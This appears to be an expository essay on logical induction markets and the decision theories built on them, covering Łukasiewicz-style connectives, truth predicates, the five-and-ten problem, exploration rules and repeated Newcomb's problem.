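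After the trade, Alice has one share and no cash, while Bob has $1 and owes a share. If the price falls to 50 cents, Alice has lost 20 cents. Bob can buy a share for 50 cents to clear his debt and keep the other 50, which is 20 cents more than he started with. If the price rises to $1, Alice's share is worth $1, and Bob can still clear his debt by spending all his cash, so the market maker risks nothing in either case.

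This safety ties up more money than the credit rule does. If C and its negation were two separate goods, a trader short one share of each would need a reserve of $2. The same trader would owe only $1 in every plausible world of the 2016 market.

### "Not", "or" and "and" as contracts

Demski obtains logical connectives by adding contracts whose payouts depend on the prices of other goods. The owner can redeem a contract on any day, and the payout must lie between $0 and $1. The market maker will not take risks, so it usually sells a contract only if another trader takes the other side. But it accepts any exchange that cannot lose it money. For example, it would trade a bet on "rain and morning clouds" for a bet on "rain", since the bet on "rain" pays whenever the other does. Such exchanges serve as implications. A dollar represents truth, and a contract that never pays represents falsehood.

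"Not G" is defined as a short sale of G together with its $1 reserve, so its price is $1 minus the price of G, even if nothing ever settles G. Applying "not" twice gives G back.

For "or" and "and", there are two natural contracts each.

| Contract | Payout | G at 70 cents, H at 60 cents | G at 70 cents, H is "not G" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak "or" | The higher of the two prices | $0.70 | $0.70 |
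| Strong "or" | The sum of the prices, up to $1 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Weak "and" | The lower of the two prices | $0.60 | $0.30 |
| Strong "and" | Any excess of the sum over $1 | $0.30 | $0.00 |

With the weak "or", "G or not G" pays the larger of p and 1 − p, which is at least 50 cents but reaches $1 only when the price of G is 0 or $1. The strong "or" restores excluded middle but breaks the classical rule that "G or G" is equivalent to G. If G costs 30 cents, the strong "G or G" pays 60 cents.

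A contract can be worth more than it would pay today, because its owner may choose when to redeem it. If "the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7" costs 10 cents, the weak contract on this sentence or its negation would pay 90 cents now. It would pay $1 once someone had calculated the digit, so a trader who expected that to happen would offer nearly $1 now. No calculation will ever decide C, and if its price stays at 50 cents, the weak contract on C or its negation never pays more than that. Excluded middle would therefore fail only for goods that nobody expects the market to settle at 0 or $1, though Demski has yet to work out when a market's goods follow classical logic.

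These contracts also lose information that probabilities contain. For two independent fair coins, the probability that at least one lands heads is 75 per cent. With both goods at 50 cents, the weak "or" pays 50 cents and the strong "or" pays $1. These are the lowest and highest probabilities that the "or" could have, given only that each part has probability one half. The right value depends on how the two sentences are related. In the 2016 market, the plausible worlds reflect some of those relationships.

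The connectives resemble those of the infinite-valued logic of the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, in which a sentence can have any truth value from 0 to 1. The Open Logic Project's *Łukasiewicz logic* gives the same functions for "not" and for the weak "and" and "or". It sets the value of "if x then y" to the smaller of 1 and 1 − (x − y), which makes the strong "G or H" the same as "if not G, then H". Demski considers the two logics very similar but has not checked every detail.

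He tentatively interprets the result as a logic of vagueness, suited to ideas that nobody has yet made precise, and expects anyone attached to classical logic to be unconvinced. C is a hard case for his interpretation because it is a precise claim about the natural numbers, so a price of 50 cents looks more like a sign of ignorance about C than a sign that C is half true.

### Proof and truth inside the market

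Demski adds a trader with unlimited wealth to make prices respond to proofs again. As soon as a theorem prover lists a sentence, this trader offers $1 for every share of it, and nobody will sell for less again. The trader's unlimited wealth does not ruin the market, because the trader never reverses a decision. Its purchases move money once, from those who bet against the sentence to those who bet on it. A trader with the same wealth who repeatedly pushed a price up to 80 cents and back down to 20 would lose unlimited money to anyone who noticed the pattern.

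The wealthy trader would enforce classical logic for the sentences of arithmetic, as well as PA's theorems. "C or not C" would therefore cost $1 even while the weak contract on C and "not C" paid 50 cents.

Demski also considers adding sentences about truth, with "x is true" always costing the same as x. Tarski's theorem rules this out in classical logic because of the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". In the market, the liar sentence's price must equal $1 minus itself, so the price is 50 cents.

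Infinite collections of sentences are harder to handle. In *Arithmetic and Truth in Łukasiewicz's Infinitely Valued Logic* (1995), Greg Restall proved that arithmetic with such a truth predicate is omega-inconsistent. An omega-inconsistent theory proves that some number lacks a property, but also proves, for each particular number, that it has the property. His proof uses a sentence R, which states that at least one of R₁, R₂, R₃, ... is not true. R₁ joins two copies of R with the strong "and", R₂ joins three, and so on. If R has value 1 − δ, each further copy lowers the value by δ until it reaches zero.

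On any market day, only finitely many of these sentences are for sale, and consistent prices exist. If there are N of them besides R, the cheapest costs 1 − (N + 1)δ. R costs 1 minus that, or (N + 1)δ, and setting this equal to 1 − δ gives δ = 1/(N + 2). With 8 such sentences R costs 90 cents, and with 98 it costs 99 cents. As N grows, the price of R approaches $1, and so does the price of each particular Rₙ. In the limit, the market assigns probability 1 to every Rₙ and also to the claim that one of them is not true. The extensions of PA that contain "not C" along with every Con(n) have the same defect.

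It seems to Demski that this approach works on each finite day, but he is not sure he endorses it. His alternative is to give "x is true" the price that x approaches in the limit, which presupposes that prices converge. The earlier convergence argument probably carries over because it relies only on resale, but Demski has not fully specified an algorithm or proved any counterpart of the 2016 theorems.

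He also has doubts about the idea itself. No program can determine in general what a price will approach, so he expects that "x is true" and x will not always match. Even ideal deliberation might settle on a wrong answer. Because every good would have some final price, the definition would also assign a degree of truth to nonsense.

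## Choosing actions by market prices

An agent has to act on the prices it has, whereas a reasoner that only sets prices can leave a question open forever. The most direct way to act on prices is logical inductor decision theory, which Demski defines in a comment on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. The agent's utility is a bounded quantity that the market can price, and the agent takes the action with the highest conditional expected utility.

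### The expected value of a quantity

A share is worth either $1 or nothing, but a payoff can take many values. An arithmetical formula can specify a quantity, such as "the output of this program on input 7", if PA proves that the formula is true of exactly one number.

To get an expected value from the prices of sentences, one uses a series of thresholds. For a utility U between 0 and 1 and k thresholds,

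E(U) = (1/k) · [P(U > 0) + P(U > 1/k) + P(U > 2/k) + … + P(U > (k − 1)/k)].

For a payoff of up to $10 and thresholds $1 apart, the expected payoff in dollars is the sum of ten prices. Suppose the prices give a 30 per cent chance of $5 and a 70 per cent chance of $10. The five sentences from "more than $0" to "more than $4" then cost $1 each, and the five from "more than $5" to "more than $9" cost 70 cents each. The ten prices add up to $8.50, which equals 0.3 × $5 + 0.7 × $10.

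The threshold formula averages numbers between 0 and 1, so its result always stays in that range. Pricing intervals, such as "between $8 and $9", and weighting each by its price could give an estimate outside the possible range, because the early prices of a logical inductor can be incoherent. If "between $8 and $9" and "between $9 and $10" both cost 90 cents, the lower ends of the two intervals alone contribute 0.9 × 8 + 0.9 × 9 = $15.30, more than the highest possible payoff. The threshold formula can round a value up by as much as 1/k, so the number of thresholds increases by one each day to shrink the error.

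For a conditional expectation, each price in the formula becomes a ratio. If a is the sentence that the agent takes a certain action, then

P(U > t | a) = P(U > t and a) / P(a).

The 2016 definition sets this ratio to 1 when the price of a is zero. An action priced at exactly zero therefore gets the highest possible expectation, and the agent takes it. This offers little protection against bad conditional expectations, because the ordinary ratio applies at any price above zero, even a millionth of a cent.

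### The ordinary conditional bet

The ratio is also the price of a bet. A trader who wants to bet on A only if B is true can buy one share of "A and B" and q shares of "not B". If B is false, the first share is worthless and the others pay q dollars. For this to return exactly what the trader spent, q has to equal the total cost:

q = P(A and B) + q · (1 − P(B)).

Solving for q gives P(A and B) / P(B), which is P(A | B). The calculation assumes that the prices of B and "not B" add up to $1.

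Suppose B costs 40 cents and "A and B" costs 30 cents, so P(A | B) is 0.75. The trader pays 30 cents for the share of "A and B" and 0.75 × 60 = 45 cents for three-quarters of a share of "not B", for a total of 75 cents.

| Outcome | Share of "A and B" | 0.75 shares of "not B" | Total payout | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | $1.00 | $0.00 | $1.00 | $0.25 |
| B true, A false | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 | −$0.75 |
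| B false | $0.00 | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.00 |

A trader who thinks 75 cents is too high can sell the same combination. One such bet for each threshold adds up to a bet on the payoff itself. This combined bet also returns the stake if the agent takes a different action.

### A wrong price that costs nobody money

Suppose an agent chooses between $5 and $10 every day. It takes the $5 if that has the higher conditional expectation, and otherwise the $10. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that with some logical inductors this agent ends up taking the $5.

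His construction gives one trader most of the money at the start. Each day this trader places conditional bets that keep the expected payoff of taking the $5 at about $5, which is correct, and the expected payoff of taking the $10 at about zero. The deductive process lists the agent's action and the resulting payoff by the next day.

For example, suppose "the agent takes the $10" costs 1 cent, "the agent takes the $10 and receives $10" costs 0.02 cents, and the prices treat $0 as the only alternative payoff. Conditional on taking the $10, the probability of receiving $10 is then 2 per cent and the expected payoff is 20 cents. So the agent takes the $5 and receives $5, as the market predicted.

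A better-informed trader might buy 1,000 conditional bets on receiving $10. The trader pays 20 cents for shares of "takes the $10 and receives $10" and $19.80 for 20 shares of "does not take the $10". The trader would receive $1,000 if the agent took the $10, but the agent takes the $5, so the trader just gets its $20 back. The rich trader also breaks even, and can hold the price down again the next day.

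A trader who skipped the hedge and bought only the joint sentence would lose its stake every day. Reselling the combined bet does not help either, because once the deductive process has listed the agent's action, the bet is worth exactly its refund, both at resale and in every remaining plausible world. The informed trader is right about the $10 bill but never profits from this, so its influence on the price does not grow. The error is similar to the one Löb's theorem produced earlier through a valid proof, but it needs no proof because the agent's own choice removes the evidence against it.

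In this problem, a proof could correct the price. Sam Eisenstat pointed out in a reply that the payoff is by definition the value of the bill, so "takes the $10 and receives less than $10" can be disproved. If the market maker kept its prices consistent with everything already proved, that sentence would have a price of zero and the conditional expectation would be right. He describes the example as an illustration of harder problems, in which the agent does not have time to prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience.

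Another commenter suggested adding traders who always bet on every action, to keep each action's price at or above some small number ε. Eisenstat replied that this would not bankrupt the rich trader. Its bets are void unless the action happens, so it can lose money only when the agent takes the action, however likely the market considers it. He also acknowledged that the rich trader is a worst case. The dynamics of these markets are hard to analyse precisely, so nobody has shown how often such errors would arise from ordinary starting weights.

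### Forcing the agent to experiment

One remedy is to make the agent take every action at a small rate ε. Garrabrant does this by adding two rules that the agent applies before comparing expectations. It takes the $5 if the price of "the agent takes the $5" is below ε, and the $10 if the price of "the agent takes the $10" is below ε.

The rules don't need a source of random numbers. Let ε be 1 cent, and suppose the agent would otherwise take the $5. Then "The agent takes the $10" is true exactly when its own price is below 1 cent. As with the self-referring sentences described earlier, its price settles near 1 cent, and traders cannot predict whether it will be above or below. The agent takes the $10 on about one day in a hundred.

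On such a day, the trader with 1,000 conditional bets at 2 cents gains $980, and those who held the price down lose it. If the rich trader began with $1 million and lost that amount each time, it could afford about 1,000 experiments, or 100,000 days. After that, the conditional expectation for the $10 would rise to its correct value. The agent would then take the $10 except when experimenting with the $5, and would average 0.99 × $10 + 0.01 × $5 = $9.95 a day. Garrabrant states without a detailed proof that, in the long run, the proportion of days on which the agent has taken the $5 keeps returning to ε or lower, or at least as close to ε as one likes.

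The obvious drawback is that some experiments are disastrous. Demski notes that if one of the available actions is pressing a button that destroys the world, the agent will eventually press it. If the agent has an independent 1 per cent chance of pressing it each day, the chance that the button remains unpressed is about 37 per cent after 100 days and about one in 23,000 after 1,000 days.

Lowering the rate over time doesn't resolve the conflict. Suppose the agent experiments on day n with probability 1/n, starting on day 2. The chance that it has never experimented by day N is

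(1/2) · (2/3) · (3/4) · … · ((N − 1)/N) = 1/N,

which goes to zero, so it still presses the button in the end. With a probability of 1/n² instead, it has an even chance of never experimenting at all. It is then safer, but it may never learn that the $10 bill is worth $10.

A less obvious drawback is that other parties may respond differently to an experiment than to a settled habit, as in the earlier case of the security guard. Garrabrant gives an example in which the market price itself affects the payoff. The agent receives the bill it takes plus $100 times the price of "the agent takes the $5". If it nearly always takes the $5, that price is about 99 cents and it receives about $104. On the rare days when it takes the $10 as an experiment, the price is the same, because the experiment is unpredictable, and it receives about $109. The agent therefore learns that taking the $10 is worth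 $5 more, and switches. The price of "the agent takes the $5" then falls to about 1 cent, and the agent's income falls to about $11. The problem resembles Newcomb's, except that the predictor has no more information than the agent.

The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar ability that tries to imitate the agent. The opponent doesn't foresee the agent's experiments with defection, so those experiments are profitable. The agent learns to defect, and its opponent comes to expect defection.

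Garrabrant's second obstacle remains even if the predictor can foresee every experiment. Each day the agent sees a random bit, 0 or 1, and then takes either a $5 or a $10 bill. When the bit is 1, it also receives $100 times the predictor's probability that it would have taken the $5 if the bit had been 0. The best policy is to take the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1, for an average of ($5 + $110)/2 = $57.50. But an agent that sees a 1 can no longer affect what it would have done on a 0, and one that sees a 0 will not receive the extra payment. It therefore takes the $10 in both cases and averages about $10.

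An agent that chose its whole policy before seeing the bit would avoid this loss. A Bayesian agent can do this by evaluating policies with its original prior, which is called updateless decision theory. Garrabrant knew of no way to combine this with logical uncertainty, because a logical inductor has no comparable prior to return to. He considers the obstacle serious because someone who might one day have a secret has a similar reason to act the same whether or not they have one.

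### Taking an action one has proved one will not take

Agents that search for proofs have a related safeguard, called the chicken rule. Before anything else, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it immediately takes that action.

In the original five-and-ten problem, the trouble came from a proof that taking the $10 pays nothing. The agent's theory also proves that taking the $10 pays $10, and together these imply that the agent does not take it. If the agent searches long enough to prove this, the chicken rule makes it take the $10. It then receives $10, which contradicts the first proof. A theory that proves only true sentences therefore cannot contain that proof.

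For the same reason, the rule never takes effect if the theory is sound, so it doesn't make the agent press the dangerous button. The drawback is that the agent can never prove that it won't press the button, since such a proof would make it do so. An agent whose theory is unsound might find one, and the Troll Bridge problem relies on this possibility.

A reply to Garrabrant's post reports that agents with an oracle that determines which programs halt do not need the chicken rule, and suggests that the first obstacle comes from approximating such agents. Eisenstat answered that learning from experience seems to be a different kind of problem, which needs new ideas.

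In a market, the rule would be too weak by itself, because the price of "the agent takes the $10" can approach zero without any proof. The agent then never takes the $10, and every bet on the result is void. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do. This also covers cases where a proof exists, since the proof would push the price below ε.

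### Experiments that are worth their cost

An agent that plans ahead may experiment without any special rule. Suppose it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the $10 bill pays $10 every day, and that otherwise it pays nothing. Trying it once has an expected payoff of 50 cents, which is $4.50 less than taking the $5. But if the trial succeeds, the agent gains an extra $5 on every later day. If it values each day's money at γ times the previous day's, the trial is worthwhile when

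0.05 × $5 × γ/(1 − γ) > $4.50.

This holds if γ is above 18/19, so the agent has to value a dollar tomorrow at more than about 95 cents today. If the chance of success were 0.1 per cent, the threshold would be about 99.9 cents.

Demski calls this VOI-exploration, after the value of information, and prefers it to forced exploration because the agent will not press a button that it suspects would destroy the world. However, the agent gets the 5 per cent from the market, and a rich trader can push that number close to zero with bets that are void unless the agent experiments. Even a patient agent would then see no reason to try. A learning guarantee for VOI-exploration therefore needs further conditions, which Demski sets out as open questions, without a theorem. He states them for a version of causal decision theory in which the market prices counterfactual claims directly. He expects a theory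 based on conditional bets to need much the same conditions, but not the one that excludes problems like Newcomb's.

The environment must have no traps, meaning mistakes that the agent can never recover from. A weak theorem would assume this and also assume that the agent's market gives it a probability near 1 from the start. A stronger theorem would assume nothing about the initial prices and show that only a belief in traps can stop the agent from exploring enough. This is difficult because the rich trader in the five-and-ten problem discourages an experiment that everyone may know to be safe. A proof of the stronger version would have to show why a sufficiently patient agent tries the $10 anyway.

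The agent also needs adequate feedback about its utility. In the simplest case, it sees a reward each day and gives later rewards less weight, so each observation narrows the range of possible totals. Demski suggests generalising this to any utility that observations gradually determine.

Finally, some trader must be able to track the environment well enough. Bayesian guarantees often require that one of the agent's hypotheses describe the environment exactly. A logical inductor can combine traders that each capture only part of the truth, so Demski hopes for a weaker requirement. He is not sure, though, how far good predictions would lead to good decisions.

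Demski's example is a repeated game of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that can perfectly predict the agent's decisions but not the output of a random device. The agent's best option is to let the device choose each move with probability one third. A trader might bet that no option will do better than this in the long run. If the trader is right, the agent should settle on the random option, since it can learn that option's value by using it. If the trader is wrong, the opponent is playing badly and the agent can do better. Demski offers this as a possible proof. It would also have to rule out an opponent that deliberately loses for a long time to mislead the agent.

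### A goal without a deadline

Some goals never produce decisive feedback. In the procrastination paradox, for example, an agent wants only that a button be pressed someday. Each day it can reason that waiting does no harm, because it can press the button tomorrow. If it reasons this way every day, it never presses the button.

The utility is 1 if someone ever presses the button and 0 otherwise, so it is bounded. But no finite number of days without a press shows that the utility is 0. A market can still price the claim that someone ever presses the button, just as it prices C.

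In the comments on his essay, Demski argues that a logical inductor agent eventually presses the button if its logic is sound. Suppose it never did. "The button is never pressed" would then be true, so a sound theory could not refute it, and by non-dogmatism its price would settle above zero, say at 3 cents. The price of "the agent waits today" would also approach $1 as the days passed, so the conditional expectation for waiting would approach 97 cents. The conditional expectation for pressing today should approach $1, because a press today guarantees the goal. On some day, the expectation for pressing would exceed the expectation for waiting, and the agent would press the button, contradicting the assumption.

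Vanessa Kosoy, who was defending her own rival theory in the discussion, replied that she would like to see a rigorous theorem. One step of the argument does need more than the 2016 criterion. As the agent keeps waiting, the price of "the agent presses the button today" approaches zero, so the conditional expectation for pressing is a ratio of two prices that both approach zero. In the five-and-ten problem, such a ratio can stay wrong forever. Eisenstat's suggestion would repair this step, because "if the agent presses the button today, then the button is pressed on some day" has a very short proof. A market that kept its prices consistent with that proof would give pressing an expectation of $1.

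The argument is weaker if the agent has other goals. Suppose pressing on any day is worth $100 and each day of waiting brings in $1. If the price of "never pressed" settles at 3 cents, waiting is worth about $97 + $1 = $98, and the agent presses. If it settles at half a cent, waiting is worth about $100.50, and the agent may wait forever. Non-dogmatism keeps this price above zero but does not determine how far above. Demski thinks an agent would rarely have something better to do every single day, and that a proof might cover this case too, but he has not given one.

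### Testing actions inside a model

Asymptotic decision theory replaces conditional expectations with models of each action's consequences. Each model, called an embedder, is a function, possibly with some randomness, from the agent's action to a payoff. One can calculate the function's value even for an action the agent did not take, so a bet on that value need not be void.

*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes how the agent chooses among a finite list of embedders. The agent first discards those that give the wrong expected payoff for its actual behaviour. From the rest, it picks the embedder with the highest attainable payoff and takes the best action according to that embedder.

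Suppose an agent that has been taking the $5 has two embedders. Both predict that taking the $5 pays $5, but one predicts that taking the $10 pays $10 and the other predicts that it pays nothing. Both are correct about the agent's behaviour so far, so the agent picks the more optimistic one and takes the $10. If a third embedder predicted that taking the $5 pays $100, the agent would try that first, but it would receive only $5 and eventually discard that embedder. The agent therefore avoids the five-and-ten error without forced exploration. According to the writeup, it can also earn the large reward in problems like Garrabrant's, which reward predictability, provided it learns to use the correct embedder. It still fails when it has to choose a policy before seeing a random bit.

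This optimism is dangerous when the list of embedders is infinite. For example, one embedder might predict that a button gives one electric shock and then pays out forever, the next that it gives two shocks first, and so on. If the button only ever gives shocks, each press rules out one embedder but leaves infinitely many that predict a reward soon, so the agent never stops pressing. The theory also treats each choice separately, so it does not handle plans that take several steps.

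The original paper on the theory included a theorem that choosing the best action according to an embedder does at least as well in the long run as any fixed strategy on the agent's list. The writeup gives counterexamples. In one, a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes it expects the agent not to take, and one of the boxes is itself worth $10 to the agent. Always taking the same box would earn about $500 on average, because the predictor responds to the agent, not to that fixed strategy. The agent keeps switching towards the box that would have paid more and earns about $5.

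To exclude such cases, the writeup proposes considering only "regret-free" embedders, in which the agent would not have done better by optimising for a different embedder. It conjectures that asymptotic decision theory then does as well as choosing the best action in any embedder that the agent never discards. One attempted proof and two attempted disproofs failed. The writeup leaves the conjecture open but cites a game of chicken in which the agent plays against itself as a reason to suspect that it is false.

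## Bets on the action not taken: repeated Newcomb's problem

The rich trader in the five-and-ten problem could keep a price wrong without losing money because its bets were void whenever the agent took the $5. One response is to stop voiding bets and leave every share on the market whichever action the agent takes. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski applies this to a repeated version of Newcomb's problem. He suspects that a belief that costs the agent money can survive there too, because the traders who hold it also set the resale price of the shares that bet against it.

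### Two boxes and a perfect predictor

In Demski's version, a small box contains $1 and a large box contains either $10 or nothing. The agent can take either the large box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). An infallible predictor has already put $10 in the large box if it expected one-boxing, and left it empty otherwise. The agent therefore always receives $10 if it one-boxes and $1 if it two-boxes.

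Evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing because one-boxing pays $10 and two-boxing pays $1. The argument for two-boxing is that the contents of the boxes are already fixed, so taking both pays $1 more than taking the large box alone, whatever the large box contains. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* states the underlying principle that an agent should not choose an act if it knows of a particular other act that would leave it better off.

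Demski's agent faces a new pair of boxes every day, so its market has a growing record to learn from. The agent follows what he calls permissive causal decision theory. It takes the action with the highest counterfactual expectation, without any forced experiments. The rules for counterfactual beliefs are loose enough that two-boxing can count as rational. The theory is modelled on probability theory, whose axioms require a person's beliefs to fit together but don't determine which beliefs are correct. Demski describes the theory in detail because he thinks it is wrong, though Eisenstat favoured a theory of this kind for some time.

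### Shares that outlast the choice

The market needs a new kind of sentence, cf(A | B), which means "if B were the case, A would be the case". It is a basic sentence with its own price, which the market does not calculate from the prices of A and B. One axiom connects it to the facts by requiring that A is true whenever cf(A | B) and B are both true.

Let B be "the agent one-boxes today" and A be "the agent receives $1". If the agent one-boxes and receives $10, the axiom refutes cf(A | B), so anyone holding a share in it loses. If the agent two-boxes, B is false and the axiom implies nothing about cf(A | B).

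Demski would also like exactly one of cf(A | B) and cf(not A | B) to be true, so that the prices behave like probabilities. He is wary of adding much more logic, because an agent that knows its own action might then be unable to consider any other action without contradiction. Counterfactuals were supposed to remove that problem.

A bundle of these shares, one for each payoff threshold, gives a share in the payoff itself. Each one-box or two-box share is worth whatever that action would bring on a given day. Both shares stay on the market after the agent has chosen. The share in the chosen action settles at the actual payoff. The other share never settles, so its owner gets only the resale payout, as with a share in the consistency of PA.

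### Physical and logical causation

Let p be the price of "the agent one-boxes today". Demski considers two groups of traders who agree on p but value the new shares differently.

Physical-causation traders treat the contents of the large box as fixed. The box holds $10 with probability p, so they value the one-box share at 10p dollars and the two-box share at 1 + 10p. Logical-causation traders assume that the prediction would have matched whatever the agent did, so they value the one-box share at $10 and the two-box share at $1.

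| Price of "one-boxes" | Physical: one-box share | Physical: two-box share | Logical: one-box share | Logical: two-box share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1 | $10 | $1 |
| 0.2 | $2 | $3 | $10 | $1 |
| 0.5 | $5 | $6 | $10 | $1 |
| 1 | $10 | $11 | $10 | $1 |

When the traders are sure what the agent will do, the two groups agree on the value of the action it takes and disagree only about the other one. The day's payoff then gives almost no evidence about which group is right. If the physical traders have most of the money, the agent two-boxes, because they always value two-boxing at $1 more than one-boxing. It would one-box only as an experiment to gain information.

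The interesting days are those when nobody can predict the agent's choice because the two actions look about equally good once it counts what it might learn. At p = 0.5, the physical traders value the one-boxing share at $5 and the two-boxing share at $6. The agent receives $10 if it one-boxes and $1 if it two-boxes. In both cases the logical traders are right about the chosen action and the physical traders are off by $5, so one would expect money to flow from the physical traders to the logical ones.

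### One day's trading

Suppose the physical traders set the prices, and a logical trader buys a one-box share for $5 and shorts a two-box share for $6. The agent then one-boxes and receives $10. The one-box share rises to $10, so the logical trader gains $5. But the physical traders now know that the large box was full, so they conclude that two-boxing would have paid $11. The logical trader owes a two-box share that now costs $11, so it loses the $5 it had gained.

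Both groups agree about what was in the boxes but disagree about what would have been in them if the agent had chosen differently, so opening the boxes cannot settle their disagreement. The price of the two-box share can therefore stay at $11 forever, and Demski says that any money the logical traders staked on a two-boxing payoff of $1 is "probably lost for good". He leaves open whether such traders necessarily lose money over time or whether some break even.

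A short calculation, which is not in his essay, gives an answer on the assumption that the physical traders alone set all prices, before and after the choice. Let a logical trader hold a one-box shares and be short b two-box shares. If the agent one-boxes, the shares rise from 10p to 10 and from 1 + 10p to 11, so each gains 10(1 − p) dollars. The trader's result is

10(1 − p) · a − 10(1 − p) · b = 10(1 − p)(a − b).

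If the agent two-boxes, the physical traders conclude that the large box was empty. The one-box share falls from 10p to 0 and the two-box share from 1 + 10p to 1, so each loses 10p dollars. The trader's result is −10p(a − b). If p is accurate, the average result is

p · 10(1 − p)(a − b) − (1 − p) · 10p(a − b) = 0.

The table shows some examples for p = 0.2, when the physical traders price the shares at $2 and $3.

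| Holding | Agent one-boxes (1 day in 5) | Agent two-boxes (4 days in 5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One one-box share | +$8 | −$2 | $0 |
| Short one two-box share | −$8 | +$2 | $0 |
| Both of these | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Three one-box shares, short one two-box share | +$16 | −$4 | $0 |

The loss Demski describes is real. It is the $8 in the second row, but the logical traders earn it back at $2 a day over the four days of two-boxing. On this assumption, they break even rather than steadily losing money.

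At the physical traders' prices, the two-box share always costs $1 more than the one-box share. Both are therefore bets on whether the large box is full, which depends only on what the agent does. A trader who could predict the agent better than p would make money, but it could make the same money by trading "the agent one-boxes" directly, and its success would not be evidence for logical causation.

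A trader that breaks even on average can still lose its whole allowance. If p is 0.5 every day, a trader that buys a one-box share each day wins or loses $5 a day. If the agent's choices behave like fair coin tosses and the trader has an allowance of $50, its chance of gaining $950 before it loses the $50 is only 5 per cent.

The physical traders survive because they make no false predictions about anything the market can observe. Since the predictor is perfect, they too expect $10 on every day of one-boxing and $1 on every day of two-boxing. A Bayesian who assigned prior probabilities to the two views would multiply both by the same number each day, so their ratio would never change. Demski points out more generally that experiments alone cannot distinguish between hypotheses under which an action's payoff depends on whether the agent takes it. On the permissive theory, the agent can only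 judge them by how plausible it finds them.

### Who sets the price of the other share

The commenter who earlier described two traders with a permanent disagreement applied the same idea here. After the agent has one-boxed, a physical trader trying to sell a two-box share may find that the only buyers are logical traders, who value it at $1. A physical trader who paid $6 would then also lose money on resale. Or the market maker might choose a price near the logical traders' valuation, and the logical traders would profit at the physical traders' expense. The commenter later suggested that the price of the share in the untaken action might stay where it was.

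That would change the result. At p = 0.5, the logical trader that bought a one-box share and sold a two-box share would gain $5 on the one-box share if the agent one-boxed, or $5 on the two-box share if the agent two-boxed, and lose nothing on the other share. A constant price has the same effect as a refund, since a trader can open and close a position at the same price. The logical traders would win every day and eventually take most of the physical traders' money.

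Demski replied that there is no reason to expect the price to stay constant. The physical traders can infer what was in the large box from the agent's choice, so they revise their valuation. This moves the price if they control most of the money, and he would expect it to move even if the two groups had similar influence. He had tried and failed to show that the belief in physical causation would die out, but he had not proved that it would last.

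The answer depends on how traders' orders respond to prices. Suppose every trader's order is proportional to the gap between its valuation and the price. The market then balances only at the average of the traders' valuations, weighted by how strongly each trader responds. Let w be the physical traders' share of this weight. At w = 0.5 and p = 0.5, the one-box share costs $7.50 and the two-box share $3.50. If the agent one-boxes, they rise to $10 and $6, and if it two-boxes, they fall to $5 and $1. Both shares always move by the same amount, so the earlier results are multiplied by w, and the average is still zero. The logical traders are therefore stuck even if the physical traders do not control the market, provided that the weights stay the same overnight.

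With averaged prices, one can also work out what the agent does. Its counterfactual expectation for one-boxing exceeds the one for two-boxing by

[10wp + 10(1 − w)] − [w(1 + 10p) + (1 − w)] = 9 − 10w.

An agent that considers only the day's payoff therefore one-boxes if the physical traders have less than 90 per cent of the weight. If they start with 95 per cent, the agent two-boxes and collects $1,000 over 1,000 days. If they start with 80 per cent, it one-boxes and collects $10,000. The first agent's total never reaches the second's if no observation changes the weights.

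The commenter's constant price requires traders to order a fixed quantity over a wide range of prices, as in the earlier disagreement. The continuity rule allows this if their orders change steeply at the ends of the range. The commenter asked about a shared limit on how steep an order could be, but that limit would not by itself prevent such orders. Suppose that, after one-boxing, a physical trader buys one share at any price up to $10 and reduces its order to zero as the price rises from $10 to $11. A logical trader sells one share at any price of $2 or more and reduces its order to zero as the price falls from $2 to $1. Neither order changes by more than one share per dollar, but every price from $2 to $10 balances the market.

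The commenter was also troubled that the way a trader places orders could matter as well as its beliefs. A trader's starting money is supposed to represent confidence in its way of reasoning about mathematics. If each trader combines a way of reasoning with a way of placing orders, it is unclear what confidence in the combination means, or which traders should count as having the same beliefs. No one in the thread answers this.

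Valuing shares by their payout in plausible worlds instead of by their resale price does not help the logical traders. After many days of one-boxing, a trader that has sold a two-box share each day is far ahead in worlds where two-boxing would have paid $1 and far behind in worlds where it would have paid $11. Nothing rules out either kind of world, so the trader's possible losses are unbounded and it does not exploit the market in the 2016 sense.

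The logical induction criterion may not favour either group. The deductive process never proves or refutes "Physical causation holds every day", and by the reweighting argument used earlier for the consistency of PA, the final price of such a sentence can be anywhere between 0 and 1. But that argument assumes a fixed deductive process. Here, different prices could change the agent's actions, and therefore what the deductive process lists, so the argument is suggestive but not a proof.

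### A bookmaker's case against the belief

The belief in physical causation might be irrational even if the market never corrects it. Demski's main argument is that he can Dutch-book any agent whose counterfactual expectation for an action differs from its conditional expectation, provided the agent gives that action a positive probability beforehand.

The agent with physical-causation beliefs at p = 0.5 has a conditional expectation of $10 for one-boxing and a counterfactual expectation of $5. Before the choice, a bookmaker offers it a ticket that pays the day's payoff minus $5 if the agent one-boxes, and nothing if it two-boxes. The agent knows that the payoff is $10 whenever it one-boxes, so it expects the ticket to pay $5 with probability one half. It therefore values the ticket at $2.50 and buys it for $2.

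At the moment of choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for $1. The agent compares its options by counterfactual expectation. If it one-boxed, it would expect a payoff of $5, so the ticket would be worth $5 − $5 = $0. If it two-boxed, the ticket would pay nothing. Selling is better in both cases, so the agent sells and has lost $1 whichever boxes it takes.

The bookmaker does not need to know what the agent will do. It uses only p and the two expectations, all of which the agent knows, and the agent learns nothing new between the two offers. Dividing all the amounts by 1,000 would still leave a guaranteed loss, but one too small to affect the choice between the boxes unless the agent was almost indifferent.

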